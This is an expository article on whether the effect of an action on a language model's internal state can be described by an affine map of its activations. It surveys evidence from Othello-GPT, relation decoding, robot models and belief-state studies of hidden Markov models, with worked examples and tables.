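# Are the effects of actions linear in a language model's activations?

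## What it means for an action's effect to be linear

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. When the text describes a changing situation, a good prediction depends on the situation's current state. For example, "the cup is red; someone fills it with blue; the cup is now" should continue with "blue". Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, have found traces of such states in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. An action might change these traces by one fixed rule, the same for every cup and every starting colour, and that rule might be as simple as a matrix multiplication followed by an addition. Someone who knew the rule could predict the model's internal state after an action without running the model on the longer text. They could also chain such predictions over several actions,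 and sometimes work out the state before an action from the state after it.

### The residual stream and the cup

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total for each token the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer deletes it, so the residual stream works as a memory that the layers share. Here, an activation means the value of the residual stream at a given layer and token for a given input. *A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps* (Yang,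 2026) tested actions on coloured containers in Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model in which each activation is a list of 2,560 numbers.

Suppose the cup is in one of five states: empty, red, blue, green or yellow. The available actions are to empty it or to fill it with one of the colours. These are all setter actions, meaning that they overwrite whatever state the cup was in. Pressing a button that moves a six-position dial forward by one position is not a setter action, because the dial's new position depends on its old one.

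Let h be the activation at the last token of a prompt that describes the cup, and let h′ be the activation at the same layer and the last token when the prompt continues with the action. The model itself produces h′, so h′ is a natural choice for the action's endpoint. For each action, researchers fit a function A, called an action map, so that A(h) is close to h′.

### Three kinds of action map

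The simplest candidate is a translation, A(h) = h + b, which adds the same vector b to every activation. A linear map, A(h) = Wh, multiplies the activation by a matrix W. An affine map, A(h) = Wh + b, does both. People often say "linear" when they mean affine, and the difference is small in practice. If one coordinate of the activation always equals 1, multiplying by a matrix can add b through that coordinate.

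A translation by b cannot represent a setter. If adding b turns both "red" and "green" into "blue", then "red" and "green" must be the same vector. A translation cannot represent the dial either. Six presses of the button return the dial to its start, but six additions of b move the activation by 6b, which is zero only if b is zero.

An affine map can represent a setter, because W can erase the old state and b can add the new one. Suppose an activation is a sum h = c + s, where s depends only on the colour and c carries everything else, such as which cup it is and how the story is worded. Suppose also that the two parts lie in separate subspaces, so that some matrix P keeps s and removes c. Then "fill with blue" has W = I − P, where I is the identity matrix, and b = s_blue. The result is c + s_blue for every starting colour. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such erasure in real transformers,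 where some components seem to clear part of the residual stream by reading information and writing its negative.

The natural choice for the dial is to space its six positions evenly around a circle and have W rotate the plane by 60 degrees. Applying W six times must return every position to where it started. If W had only real eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches the directions that it leaves in place), applying it twice would already do this, so the six positions could not all be distinct. W therefore needs complex eigenvalues, which means that it rotates at least one plane.

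*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for linear recurrent neural networks, which by construction update their internal state by an affine map, with each input token selecting the matrix and the bias. With numbers of finite precision, such a network can count modulo m, for any m that is not a power of two, only if some product of the matrices in one of its layers has a non-real eigenvalue. Even flipping a light switch, represented by the map h → 1 − h between 0 and 1, requires a factor of −1. The allowed range of eigenvalues also affects what a network learns in training. On the task of telling whether a long string of bits holds an odd number of ones, the best of three runs of Mamba, a well-known linear recurrent network, scored 0.000 (chance level) when its eigenvalues had to lie between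 0 and 1, and 1.000 (perfect) when they could go down to −1.

Setters and counters are also less arbitrary examples than they look. Krohn and Rhodes published a theorem in 1965 showing that every system with finitely many states can be decomposed into a cascade of simpler ones. In each of these, an action either overwrites the state or rearranges the states without merging any two. Grazzi and colleagues build on this theorem and represent overwriting with a zero matrix and a bias, which is the same map as the cup's except that there is nothing else to preserve.

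### Chaining, reordering and undoing

One-step prediction asks whether A(h) lands near h′. If each action really has its own affine map, more follows. Doing action 1 and then action 2 should give

A₂(A₁(h)) = W₂(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ = W₂W₁h + W₂b₁ + b₂,

which is again an affine map and needs no new fitting. This is composition, and the activation to compare it with is the natural endpoint of a prompt that includes both actions. For "fill with red" followed by "fill with blue", the term W₂b₁ vanishes, since b₁ is a pure colour vector and W₂ erases colour. What remains is c + s_blue, as it should be.

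Composition is a harder test than one-step prediction because its second step starts from a predicted activation. If the first map's prediction is off by a vector e, the second map turns that error into W₂e and adds its own error. An ideal setter would erase the part of e that lies in the colour subspace and leave the rest unchanged.

The commutator is the difference between the two orders, A₂(A₁(h)) − A₁(A₂(h)). Written out, it is

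(W₂W₁ − W₁W₂)h + (W₂b₁ + b₂) − (W₁b₂ + b₁).

The commutator of two translations is always zero, so order never matters if every action is a translation. Filling a cup with red and then blue, minus the reverse order, should give s_blue − s_red, while actions on two different cups should commute. A commutator of the right size is weak evidence on its own, because if both orders miss their natural endpoints by the same vector, the error cancels in the subtraction. Yang similarly notes that comparing a correct order with a reversed one can give the right result when neither endpoint is accurate.

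An affine map has an inverse, A⁻¹(h′) = W⁻¹(h′ − b), only if W is invertible. The inverse of turning the dial is a rotation the other way. A setter has no inverse because it sends all five states to one, and no function can recover the original state. Emptying a cup undoes a fill only if the cup was empty before. A real model's prompt still contains the word "red" after the cup has turned blue, and the activation may keep some trace of that word outside the part that represents the current colour. The fitted W could then be invertible even though the action in the world is not reversible.

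### Measuring the miss

Distances between activations have no natural unit, and they differ a good deal from layer to layer. Yang therefore scores the container experiment by relative error, the distance from the prediction to the natural endpoint divided by the distance that the activation moved:

‖A(h) − h′‖ / ‖h′ − h‖.

The relative error is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a prediction of no change, whatever the layer. If the action moves the activation by 10 units and the prediction lands 4 units from the endpoint, the relative error is 0.4. The relative error is undefined when the activation does not move, and it can become very large when the activation moves only a little.

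For small artificial worlds, where every state and transition is known, Yang instead uses a normalised error, which is the root-mean-square error divided by a fixed measure of how widely the targets spread. This is not comparable with the relative error. On a dial with 60 positions around a circle of radius 1, one step covers a distance of about 0.10, while each position is at distance 1 from the mean of all positions. Predicting no change has a relative error of 1, but its normalised error is about 0.10 if spread is measured by distance from the mean. A prediction that ignores the action can therefore have a low normalised error.

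### Why a good fit on seen data proves nothing

In a space of many dimensions, an affine map can fit pairs of activations from before and after an action with no error, even if the action's effect is not affine.

A set of points is affinely independent if none of them lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the others. Three points that are not on one line are affinely independent, and so are the four corners of a tetrahedron. Suppose n starting activations are affinely independent, and let X be the matrix whose columns are these activations, each with a 1 appended. The columns are then linearly independent, so X has a left inverse X⁺, with X⁺X = I. Let Y be the matrix whose columns are the corresponding endpoints, and define M = YX⁺. Then MX = YX⁺X = Y, so M, which contains both W and b, sends each starting activation exactly to its endpoint. This works for any endpoints,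 so the fit would be exact even if they were chosen at random.

Tu, Rowley and colleagues (2013), in *On Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, a paper on analysing fluid flows, show that a matrix mapping inputs X to outputs Y exists if and only if, whenever a weighted sum of the inputs is zero, the sum of the outputs with the same weights is also zero. Linearly independent inputs always meet this condition, even when the process that produced the data is non-linear. Many matrices may then fit the data, and the standard method, the pseudoinverse, gives the one with the smallest sum of squared entries.

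A space of d dimensions can contain at most d + 1 affinely independent points, or 2,561 for Qwen3-4B. Yang fitted each action map in that model on 500 pairs of activations. Unless the input activations were affinely dependent, an unrestricted affine map could have fitted all 500 pairs exactly, whatever rule related the two activations in each pair.

### A counter with six positions

The dial shows the difference between a fit and a law in numbers small enough to check by hand. The action is "add one, modulo 6", so 0 goes to 1, 1 goes to 2, and so on until 5 goes back to 0. We fit a map on the starting points, or sources, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and leave 4 and 5 out of the fitting as held-out sources.

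Suppose first that the positions lie on a circle of radius 1, with position k at an angle of 60k degrees. An affine map of the plane is fixed by where it sends three points that are not on one line, so the only one that fits the four sources is the rotation by 60 degrees. This rotation also sends 4 to 5 and 5 to 0 without error. The fourth source was already a small test, since a rule that was not affine could have failed there.

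If the positions are instead six orthogonal unit vectors, e₀ to e₅, the rule is still exactly linear, because a matrix can send each vector to the next. But the four sources e₀ to e₃ aren't enough to determine that matrix. The smallest linear map that fits them sends each source to the next vector and every direction orthogonal to all four sources to zero. The prediction for source e₄ is therefore the zero vector. This is at distance 1 from the correct endpoint e₅, and the true move from e₄ to e₅ has length √2, so the relative error is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

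That number is awkward because the map has no information about what happens after position 4, yet it scores well below 1, the score for predicting no change. The table gives the relative error of several predictions, which is the same for sources 4 and 5.

| Prediction for a held-out source | Positions on a circle | Positions at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 1 |
| Average translation over the fitted sources | 1.39 | 1.15 |
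| Always the zero vector | 1 | 0.71 |
| Smallest linear map | 0 | 0.71 |
| Smallest affine map | 0 | 0.76 |

When the positions are at right angles to each other, the linear map does better than both "no change" and the translation, because its prediction is zero. Adding a bias makes the prediction slightly worse by pulling it towards the endpoints the map was fitted on. The matrix here is a look-up table with a separate, unconnected entry for each position.

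A test of action maps therefore has to score them on held-out sources and compare them with baselines that don't use the state, namely no change, an average translation, and a constant prediction such as the zero vector or the mean endpoint. The result also depends on what the researcher holds out. With a new cup in a familiar colour, the setter described above succeeds if the colour and the rest of the activation add up, even when the colours are at right angles to each other. A starting state that the map has never seen is a harder test, which the map can pass only if the states are arranged regularly, as they are on the circle.

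Language models do seem to represent some cyclic concepts as circles. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports circular representations of weekdays and months on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". But a circular representation doesn't prove that the model computes by rotating it. GPT-2 has these circles and still gets almost all of the questions wrong. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August with an ordinary addition mechanism, built on periodic features suited to base-10 numbers. The model uses the same neurons for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. The layout itself is still debated, and *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines whether activations that appear to lie between two weekdays have moved around the ring or undergone a translation that depends on the context.

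### Linear readout and linear layers

Much of the literature on "linear" representations tests whether a state can be read out linearly, by training a probe (a small classifier or regression) to predict the state from the activation. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), linear probes decode the final state of beakers and other objects from a language model's activations, and one baseline assumes that nothing has changed since the start of the text. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use the same idea to define a "world model" in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*. By their definition, a network contains a world model if a simple function, typically a linear one, maps its internal state to a simplified state of the world. They leave the effect of actions to future work. They also warn that a linear readout can be trivial in high dimensions,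 for the same reason that an affine fit can, because a linear map can take linearly independent vectors to almost any target.

A property can be linearly readable from an activation even when an action's effect on that activation is not linear. Imagine a counter that runs from 0 to 9 and whose activation at count k is the pair (k, k³). The count is linearly readable because it is the first coordinate. But "add one" is not affine, because (k + 1)³ contains the term 3k², which cannot be written as a combination of k, k³ and a constant. Similarly, in the cup example, a probe may correctly read "blue" from a predicted activation that is far from the natural endpoint, because the probe's output depends on only a few directions and is unaffected by error in the others.

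Linearity between layers is also a separate property. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, but the activation at one layer is not a linear function of the activations at the layer before, as *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out. An action map relates the activations of two prompts at the same layer, and this relation can be affine even if the computation that produced the activations is non-linear.

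## The case that action effects are linear

If a probe can read a state linearly, there is good reason to expect that actions change the state linearly too, though the probe alone does not prove it. Layers add vectors to the residual stream and read from it through matrix multiplications, so a direction that stands for "the cup is red" is easy to write and read. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tentatively suggest that linear representations emerge because they are easy to read. They trace the linear representation hypothesis to research on word vectors by Mikolov and colleagues in 2013. If a model stores a situation's state as directions, an action should only have to remove one direction and add another.

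Suppose an activation splits into context and state as before, h = c + s, and the vectors for the possible states are affinely independent. An affine map can send such points anywhere, so for any rule that turns old states into new ones, some affine map carries out the rule and leaves c unchanged. This holds whether the rule overwrites the state, adds one to it or shuffles the states arbitrarily. The counter with activations (k, k³) is an exception only because its ten points lie in a plane, where at most three points can be affinely independent. A model whose activations have thousands of dimensions can easily give each colour of a cup its own direction.

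Most of the evidence for this view predates 2025 and comes from experiments on related questions. How strongly it supports the view depends on what each experiment measured.

### Beakers with swappable contents

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* studies BART and T5, two language models in which an encoder turns a whole text into vectors and a decoder writes the continuation. Each text lists the contents of several beakers, then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix. The researchers fine-tuned both models to predict the next instruction. They then trained a linear probe to predict a beaker's contents at the end of the text from the encoder's vectors for that beaker's opening description, such as "the first beaker has 2 green".

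On T5, the probe was right for 75.5% of the beakers. This was a modest improvement over predicting no change, which scored 62.7%, and over probes on a randomly initialised network, which scored 64.9%. The probe got every beaker right in only 14.3% of texts. Fine-tuning contributed little to the beaker result, since T5 without it still reached 74.1%. The probe did better on text adventures with rooms, chests and doors, where it was right for 96.9% of the entities, compared with 74.1% for predicting no change.

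The paper's editing experiment comes closer to an action. The researchers encoded two texts with the same opening, one of which ends by draining beaker 1 and the other by draining beaker 2. In the first encoding, they replaced the vectors for beaker 2's opening description with the corresponding vectors from the second. No text had produced this mixture, but it should represent a situation in which both beakers are empty. T5's decoder wrote instructions consistent with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time from the mixture, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% from the two unedited encodings. For BART, the figures were 57.7%, 20.4% and 16.1%.

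So one can combine the effects of two separate actions without encoding a text that contains both. But the edit replaces whole vectors rather than adding a fixed displacement, so it could work just as well if draining a beaker changed those vectors in a highly non-linear way. The paper also scores the mixture by what the decoder writes, which is a poor measure of how far the mixture is from the encoding of a text in which both beakers are drained.

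Later work found the same kind of linear readout in a larger model. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned the nine-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 to write plans for puzzles such as stacking blocks. Training on sequences of valid actions was enough for linear probes to read some, but not all, facts about the intermediate states from the activations.

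### A board made of directions

Othello-GPT is a small transformer with eight layers and 512 numbers per activation. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it to predict legal moves in Othello. In this game, two players place discs on a 64-square board and flip any opposing discs they enclose between two of their own. The model receives only the names of the squares played. Li and colleagues could decode the board well only with non-linear probes, while a linear probe for "black", "white" and "empty" stayed at about 75% accuracy. Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the viewpoint of the player to move, and linear accuracy rose to 99.6% in the best layer.

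The labels matter because a disc's colour depends on the product of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let p be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The colour is then mp, with +1 for black and −1 for white, and no linear function of m and p equals their product. Both sets of labels describe the same board, but the model's directions match only one set.

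Adding these directions to the residual stream changes the moves that the model predicts. Nanda and colleagues took 1,000 positions, chose an altered board for each, and added the matching direction at every layer. They counted an error whenever the model missed a move that was legal on the altered board or predicted one that was illegal. When the alteration changed a disc's owner, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the added direction to 0.10 with it. An earlier method, which used gradient descent with a non-linear probe to search for the right activation, reached 0.12. When the alteration removed a disc, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

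The mechanism for updating "empty" looks like a translation. A square stays occupied once someone has played on it, so the model only needs to record which squares have appeared in the text. Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, do this in the first layer by adding a vector for each played square to the residual streams of later tokens. For the best-matching head, this vector had an average cosine of −0.86 with the square's "empty" direction (−1 would mean exactly opposite). Playing on A4 therefore adds the same vector, roughly opposite to the "A4 is empty" direction, whatever the rest of the board looks like.

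Ownership cannot work this way, because "mine" and "yours" swap at every turn. Suppose, for simplicity, that a disc contributes +d to the activation when it is "mine" and −d when it is "yours". Each move then reverses the sign for every disc already on the board, except the discs it flips.

| Disc before the move | What the move does to it | Disc after the move | Change in the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
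| Mine | Nothing | Yours | −2d |
| Yours | Nothing | Mine | +2d |
| Yours | Captures it | Yours | None |

After a move, an untouched disc changes sign, while a captured disc keeps its label. Changing an untouched disc's sign requires adding −2d if it starts at +d, and +2d if it starts at −d. No single vector can do both, so a move is not a translation, even though adding a vector is enough to edit the board. An affine map can handle the untouched discs by multiplying their directions by −1, as with the light switch.

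Captures are harder to represent with an affine map. In the simplest case, placing a disc next to a disc t captures t only if t is "yours" and the disc on its far side is "mine". If the activation is a sum of one vector per square, the far disc has the same influence on the result of an affine map whether t is "mine" or "yours". Under the rules, though, the far disc matters only when t is "yours", so a full Othello move cannot be an affine map of the square directions alone. It could be affine if the activation also had a direction for each relevant combination, such as "a disc here would capture t".

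Othello-GPT does compute combinations of this kind. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding of a neuron that responds when A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are both occupied, and then updates three squares. Singh, Wen and colleagues fitted small decision trees, chains of yes-or-no questions about the board, to the model's neurons. The trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, and across the model they did better than a sparse linear regression on the same information.

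The fine-tuned planners of Emami and colleagues provide similar evidence. An action in a stacking puzzle is valid only if all of its preconditions hold, and a linear probe could decode validity from the planners' activations. But the probe was applied to the action's own tokens, so the model may combine the preconditions only after it has read the action. An action map has to start from the activation before the action, where a direction for validity may not exist yet.

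Othello-GPT also has directions for the discs that the latest move flipped. A linear probe found them with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of up to 97%. Subtracting a flipped disc's direction cut the errors, measured against a board changed to match, from 1.69 to 0.49. These directions look like stored effects of an action. Nanda and colleagues call them unexpected because a transformer does not work through a game one change at a time.

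### A successful edit and a natural endpoint

A replication shows that a linear probe can read information from a model's activations even where editing that information has no visible effect on the model's predictions. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello models with one to eight layers and edited one layer at a time. In the eight-layer model, edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no visible effect in the last two layers, although the linear probe was near its peak accuracy there. A linear probe could also read the board from one-layer models, and the smallest played legal moves about 95% of the time, but edits to the board representation did not steer their predictions. Yang's later tests of different depths show that the location of an intervention also matters in Qwen3-4B.

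The Othello experiments evaluate an edit by counting predicted moves. Many different activations can lead to the same moves, so a successful edit doesn't show how close the edited activation is to one from a real game. Adding the "mine" direction to an activation may give the right predictions but result in an activation that no real game would produce.

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, show how large such a gap can be. Using a Llama 3.2 model and descriptions of static scenes, such as "the cup is above the table", they added the vector for "above" to the vector for "right" and compared the sum with the model's own vector for "diagonally above and to the right". Across four such diagonals, the average cosine was 0.99 in a small subspace that captures the main differences between the relations. In the full activation space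 it was 0.40, an angle of about 67 degrees. The scenes do not change, so this does not test actions, but relative error would include the mismatch in the full space.

### One affine map per relation

The closest precedent for fitting one map per action is a study of facts. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked how a model gets from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet" in a sentence about the instrument he plays. Let s be the activation at the last token of the name in a middle layer, and let F(s) be the final-layer activation from which the model predicts the next word. F covers many layers and is highly non-linear. Near a known example s₀, though, any smooth function is approximately

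F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b, with b = F(s₀) − Ws₀.

W is the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. The researchers computed W and b for eight examples of a relation, averaged them, and applied the resulting map to other subjects. They also multiplied W by a constant greater than 1, because the raw derivative underestimates how strongly the output depends on the subject. An affine fit can match any data in high dimensions, but that is much less of a concern here because the map comes from the model's derivatives at a few points, not from a regression on hundreds of pairs.

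The researchers tested 47 relations, mainly in the language model GPT-J. They measured faithfulness, the share of subjects for which the affine map and the full model give the same top prediction for the first token of the answer. For 48% of the relations, the map agreed with the model on more than half of the subjects. A translation, which adds a vector without multiplying by a matrix, did worse, so the matrix matters. For the relation from a company to its chief executive, no linear method scored above 6%, although GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. The researchers suspect that the range of possible names is too large for the model to encode linearly in a single layer.

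They also used the map in reverse to change the model's answers. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, they took the difference between the final-layer activations for "guitar" and "trumpet", multiplied it by an approximate inverse of W, and added the result to the activation for his name. For almost all relations, this edit succeeded more often than the map predicted the model's answer. An affine map can therefore be good enough to steer the model even if it describes the model's computation poorly. This is possible because the edit only has to make "guitar" the most likely word, which doesn't require reproducing the activation for a real guitarist's name.

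In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) investigated why the method works for some relations and not others. They repeated the test in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, and found faithfulness of 87.5% for a country's capital but 7.5% for a person's father. They then used only the neutral prompt "… is known for" to estimate what the model tends to associate with each subject, and checked how highly this estimate ranked the model's answer to the actual question. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. A relation seems to be linear largely because the subject's activation already contains the answer prominently. This supports linearity for a cup whose current colour the model has just processed, but gives no reason to expect it where the model still has to work out the new state.

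Rohweder and colleagues also found that the score can overstate how good the map is. When the model named the university a person attended, its first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map could score well with little information about any of them. If the researchers leave out the constant that strengthens W, the map gives much the same answer for every subject.

Word forms give a cleaner result. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Decoding of Morphology Relations in Language Models*, used the same derivatives on pairs such as "fulfill" and "fulfillment". In GPT-J, the matrix alone, with no added vector, matched the model's top prediction more than 80% of the time on most of the morphological tasks. Adding a vector without the matrix was not enough. This is evidence for the version of the linear view that uses matrices, and against the simplest version, in which every change consists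 of adding a vector. The score again covers only one predicted token, which for some derived words may also be the first token of the base word.

None of these relations is an update. Paris does not replace France the way blue replaces red, and both activations come from one pass over one text. The map also starts in a middle layer at the subject's last token and ends in the final layer at the prompt's last token, so two such maps cannot be composed without some way to carry the first map's output back to where the second starts. An action map avoids this problem because it starts and ends at the same layer.

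*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd et al., 2023) extracted vectors from a model's activations on worked examples of a task, such as naming opposites. It found that adding such a vector to the activations on a new prompt can make the model perform the task. The vector specifies which operation to perform, but later layers still compute the answer, so this result does not show that the operation itself amounts to adding a fixed vector.

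### The next scene in a robot's camera

*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali et al., 2025) comes nearest to predicting change over time. OpenVLA is a seven-billion-parameter model that takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. The researchers recorded 66,931 steps across 400 episodes. For each time step t, they averaged the model's input vectors for the parts of the image to get one embedding, e_t. They then trained probes to predict the displacement e_{t+K} − e_t from the model's activation at time t, where K was 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. They chose the displacement because consecutive scenes look so alike that a probe could predict the next embedding well by repeating the current one.

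The score is R², the share of the variance in the displacements that the probe explains. Predicting the average displacement every time, which amounts to a single translation, scores about 0. On held-out data, the best probes scored between 0.09 and 0.18 for one step, depending on the set of tasks, and between 0.52 and 0.67 for thirty steps. Molinari and colleagues attribute the low one-step scores to noise, which dominates such small changes. In every setting, probes given the activations beat probes given only the current embedding, though some of the probes given the activations also received the embedding and so had somewhat more information.

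Linear probes scored higher than small neural networks with one hidden layer of non-linear units in 42 of 48 comparisons. At the 95% level, the linear probe was significantly better in 13 comparisons, and the two were indistinguishable in the other 35. This is the most direct support here for the linear view, because using a more flexible function gave no significant improvement. However, the researchers acknowledge that 400 episodes may have been too few for the networks to learn a non-linear rule.

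The probes also differ from action maps in that a single probe covers every action, and its input activation probably already contains the movement the model is about to choose. A good score may therefore reflect information about the robot's plan as much as a rule for how a given action changes a given scene. Tests with one map per action and held-out sources, such as Yang's in Qwen3-4B, distinguish these two explanations.

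The other difference is that the probe's predictions can't be chained without the model. The probe takes an internal activation and returns a change in the input embedding, so a second prediction would need the next internal activation, which only the model can supply. Molinari and colleagues therefore trained a separate probe for each time span. The thirty-step probe predicts the whole displacement at once, so its higher score doesn't show whether thirty one-step predictions would add up to the same displacement.

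## The case that they are linear only in the right coordinates

An action's effect may follow a simple rule even if no affine map fits it in the raw activations. Linear probes for black and white discs did poorly on Othello-GPT until Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours". Actions could likewise obey exact rules for chaining and undoing that become visible only after we rescale the activations, change variables nonlinearly or add coordinates. The evidence for this view comes mostly from small models trained on artificial data and from models whose designers built in those rules.

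### Beliefs about a hidden state

A text often leaves the state of a situation uncertain, and the best a predictor can do is to assign a probability to each possible state. Hidden Markov models are a standard setting for studying this. Such a model generates text from a state that the text never names. At each step it emits a token and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Suppose there are two states and two tokens, A and B. The matrix for token A is

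T_A = [[0.6, 0.1], [0.1, 0.2]].

The first row means that, from state 1, the model emits A and stays in state 1 with probability 0.6, and emits A and moves to state 2 with probability 0.1. The second row gives the corresponding probabilities from state 2. State 1 therefore emits A with probability 0.7 and state 2 with probability 0.3.

Write an observer's belief as a row vector η, with one probability per state. When the observer reads a token with matrix T, the belief becomes

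η′ = ηT / (ηT1),

where 1 is a column of ones. The numerator is linear in η. The denominator is the probability of the token under the current belief, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1. Because the denominator depends on η, the whole update is not affine.

| Belief before A | ηT_A | Belief after A |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.1) | (0.857, 0.143) |
| (0, 1) | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.333, 0.667) |
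| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.35, 0.15) | (0.7, 0.3) |

The third belief is halfway between the first two. An affine map sends midpoints to midpoints, so any affine map that gets the first two rows right predicts about (0.595, 0.405) for the third, a relative error of 0.52. The true answer is closer to the first endpoint because state 1 is more likely to emit A, so seeing A gives state 1 more weight.

Yet these updates compose exactly. After two As, multiplying (0.5, 0.5) by T_A twice gives (0.225, 0.065), and dividing by the sum, 0.29, gives (0.776, 0.224). Rescaling after the first A as well gives the same belief, because a constant factor in η cancels in the division. An observer can therefore multiply the matrices for a whole text and rescale once at the end. An affine fit to the beliefs would not recover this rule of one fixed matrix per token.

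The rescaling matters only when the action is evidence about the state. If someone is equally likely to press the dial's button at every position, the denominator is constant and the update is linear, but if people press mostly at certain positions, a press is also evidence about where the dial was, and the update stops being linear. The rescaling makes no difference for a setter like "fill with blue", because the belief afterwards is "blue" whatever it was before. And if the text states the starting colour, the belief starts at a corner, with all its probability on one state, and an affine map can send each corner to any point. So the rescaling alone could not explain a failed affine fit for the cup.

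### Fractals in the residual stream

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers represent such beliefs. They trained small transformers to predict text generated by hidden Markov models with three to five states. One model, Mess3, has three states and three tokens. The possible beliefs about its state form a fractal inside a triangle, a shape unlikely to arise by accident. The researchers fitted an affine map from the transformer's 64-dimensional final activations to the correct beliefs, and the map's output showed the fractal. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted map sent every point to the middle of the triangle.

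A second process emits two random bits and then a third bit that depends on whether the first two differ. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about the state of this process. Many of them give the same next-token prediction, but the transformer still represented them differently. Distances between its representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. However, the beliefs were linearly readable only from all layers together, not from any single layer. An action map fitted at one layer would therefore have access to only part of the belief.

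Optimal prediction does not require this linear layout. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. They also point out that they tested only how the network represents beliefs, not how it updates them. Even if the belief update is not affine, the action could still correspond to an affine map on the activations, because the activations may contain other functions of the belief that the map can use.

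### How attention changes the update

The exact update is recursive, since each belief depends on the one before. A transformer instead processes all positions of a text in parallel, and attention combines information from earlier tokens by adding vectors. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how this affects the beliefs in one-layer transformers trained on Mess3. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that differed from the fractal of correct beliefs. The layer's MLP, a small non-linear network that processes each token separately, then changed this shape into something close to the correct one.

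The researchers derived the intermediate shape from a formula. It starts with the belief π that holds before any text and adds a correction for each earlier token, equal to how far that token alone would move the current belief away from π. In a version of the two-state example, B has the matrix [[0.2, 0.1], [0.1, 0.6]], and the state stays the same with probability 0.8 at each step. A single A moves the probability of state 1 from 0.5 to 0.7, a correction of 0.2. One step later, the state may have changed, so the correction from that A is 0.6 times as large, or 0.12. The table compares this sum of π and the corrections with the exact belief after a run of As.

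| Number of As read | Exact probability of state 1 | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.776 | 0.820 |
| 3 | 0.799 | 0.892 |
| Very many | 0.809 | 1.000 |

The sum overshoots because it adds the effect each A would have as the only evidence, but the second A has less effect once the first has made state 1 likely.

The sum also obeys an affine rule. If d is the sum minus 0.5, reading A changes d to 0.6d + 0.2 and reading B changes it to 0.6d − 0.2. More generally, the formula implies that every token multiplies the deviation from π by the same matrix and then adds its own vector. So where the formula holds in these networks, each token's update is affine when measured between attention and the MLP, but not after the MLP bends the activations.

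The formula also predicts that, in one setting of Mess3, attention to a token should shrink by a factor of 0.55 for every step back, and the trained network's attention matched this closely. In other settings the factor is negative, so a token's influence should alternate in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, and a network with a single attention head learned an incomplete version of the geometry and predicted worse. The network reached the predicted solution when it had a second head that contributed with the opposite sign. Mamba was similarly limited on the task of counting ones when its eigenvalues had to be positive. The formula matches best when tokens are only moderately informative about the state, and Piotrowski and colleagues have not characterised how the match worsens outside that range.

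### Reversible actions as matrices

When actions are reversible, there is a general reason to expect matrices. A collection of actions is a group if it contains doing nothing, a way to undo each action, and the result of any chain of actions. A representation assigns an invertible matrix ρ(g) to each action g so that chaining actions corresponds to multiplying matrices:

ρ(g₁ ∘ g₂) = ρ(g₁)ρ(g₂).

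Every reversible world with finitely many states has a representation as a look-up table, like the one that places the dial's positions at right angles. Smaller representations, such as the dial's circle, are more useful because they can predict unseen states. Rotations of a fixed set of planes always commute, so they suit the dial or movement on a grid. Swapping objects in a row requires other matrices, because swapping the first two and then the last two gives a different arrangement from swapping the last two first. Group theory does not cover setters, because they are not reversible.

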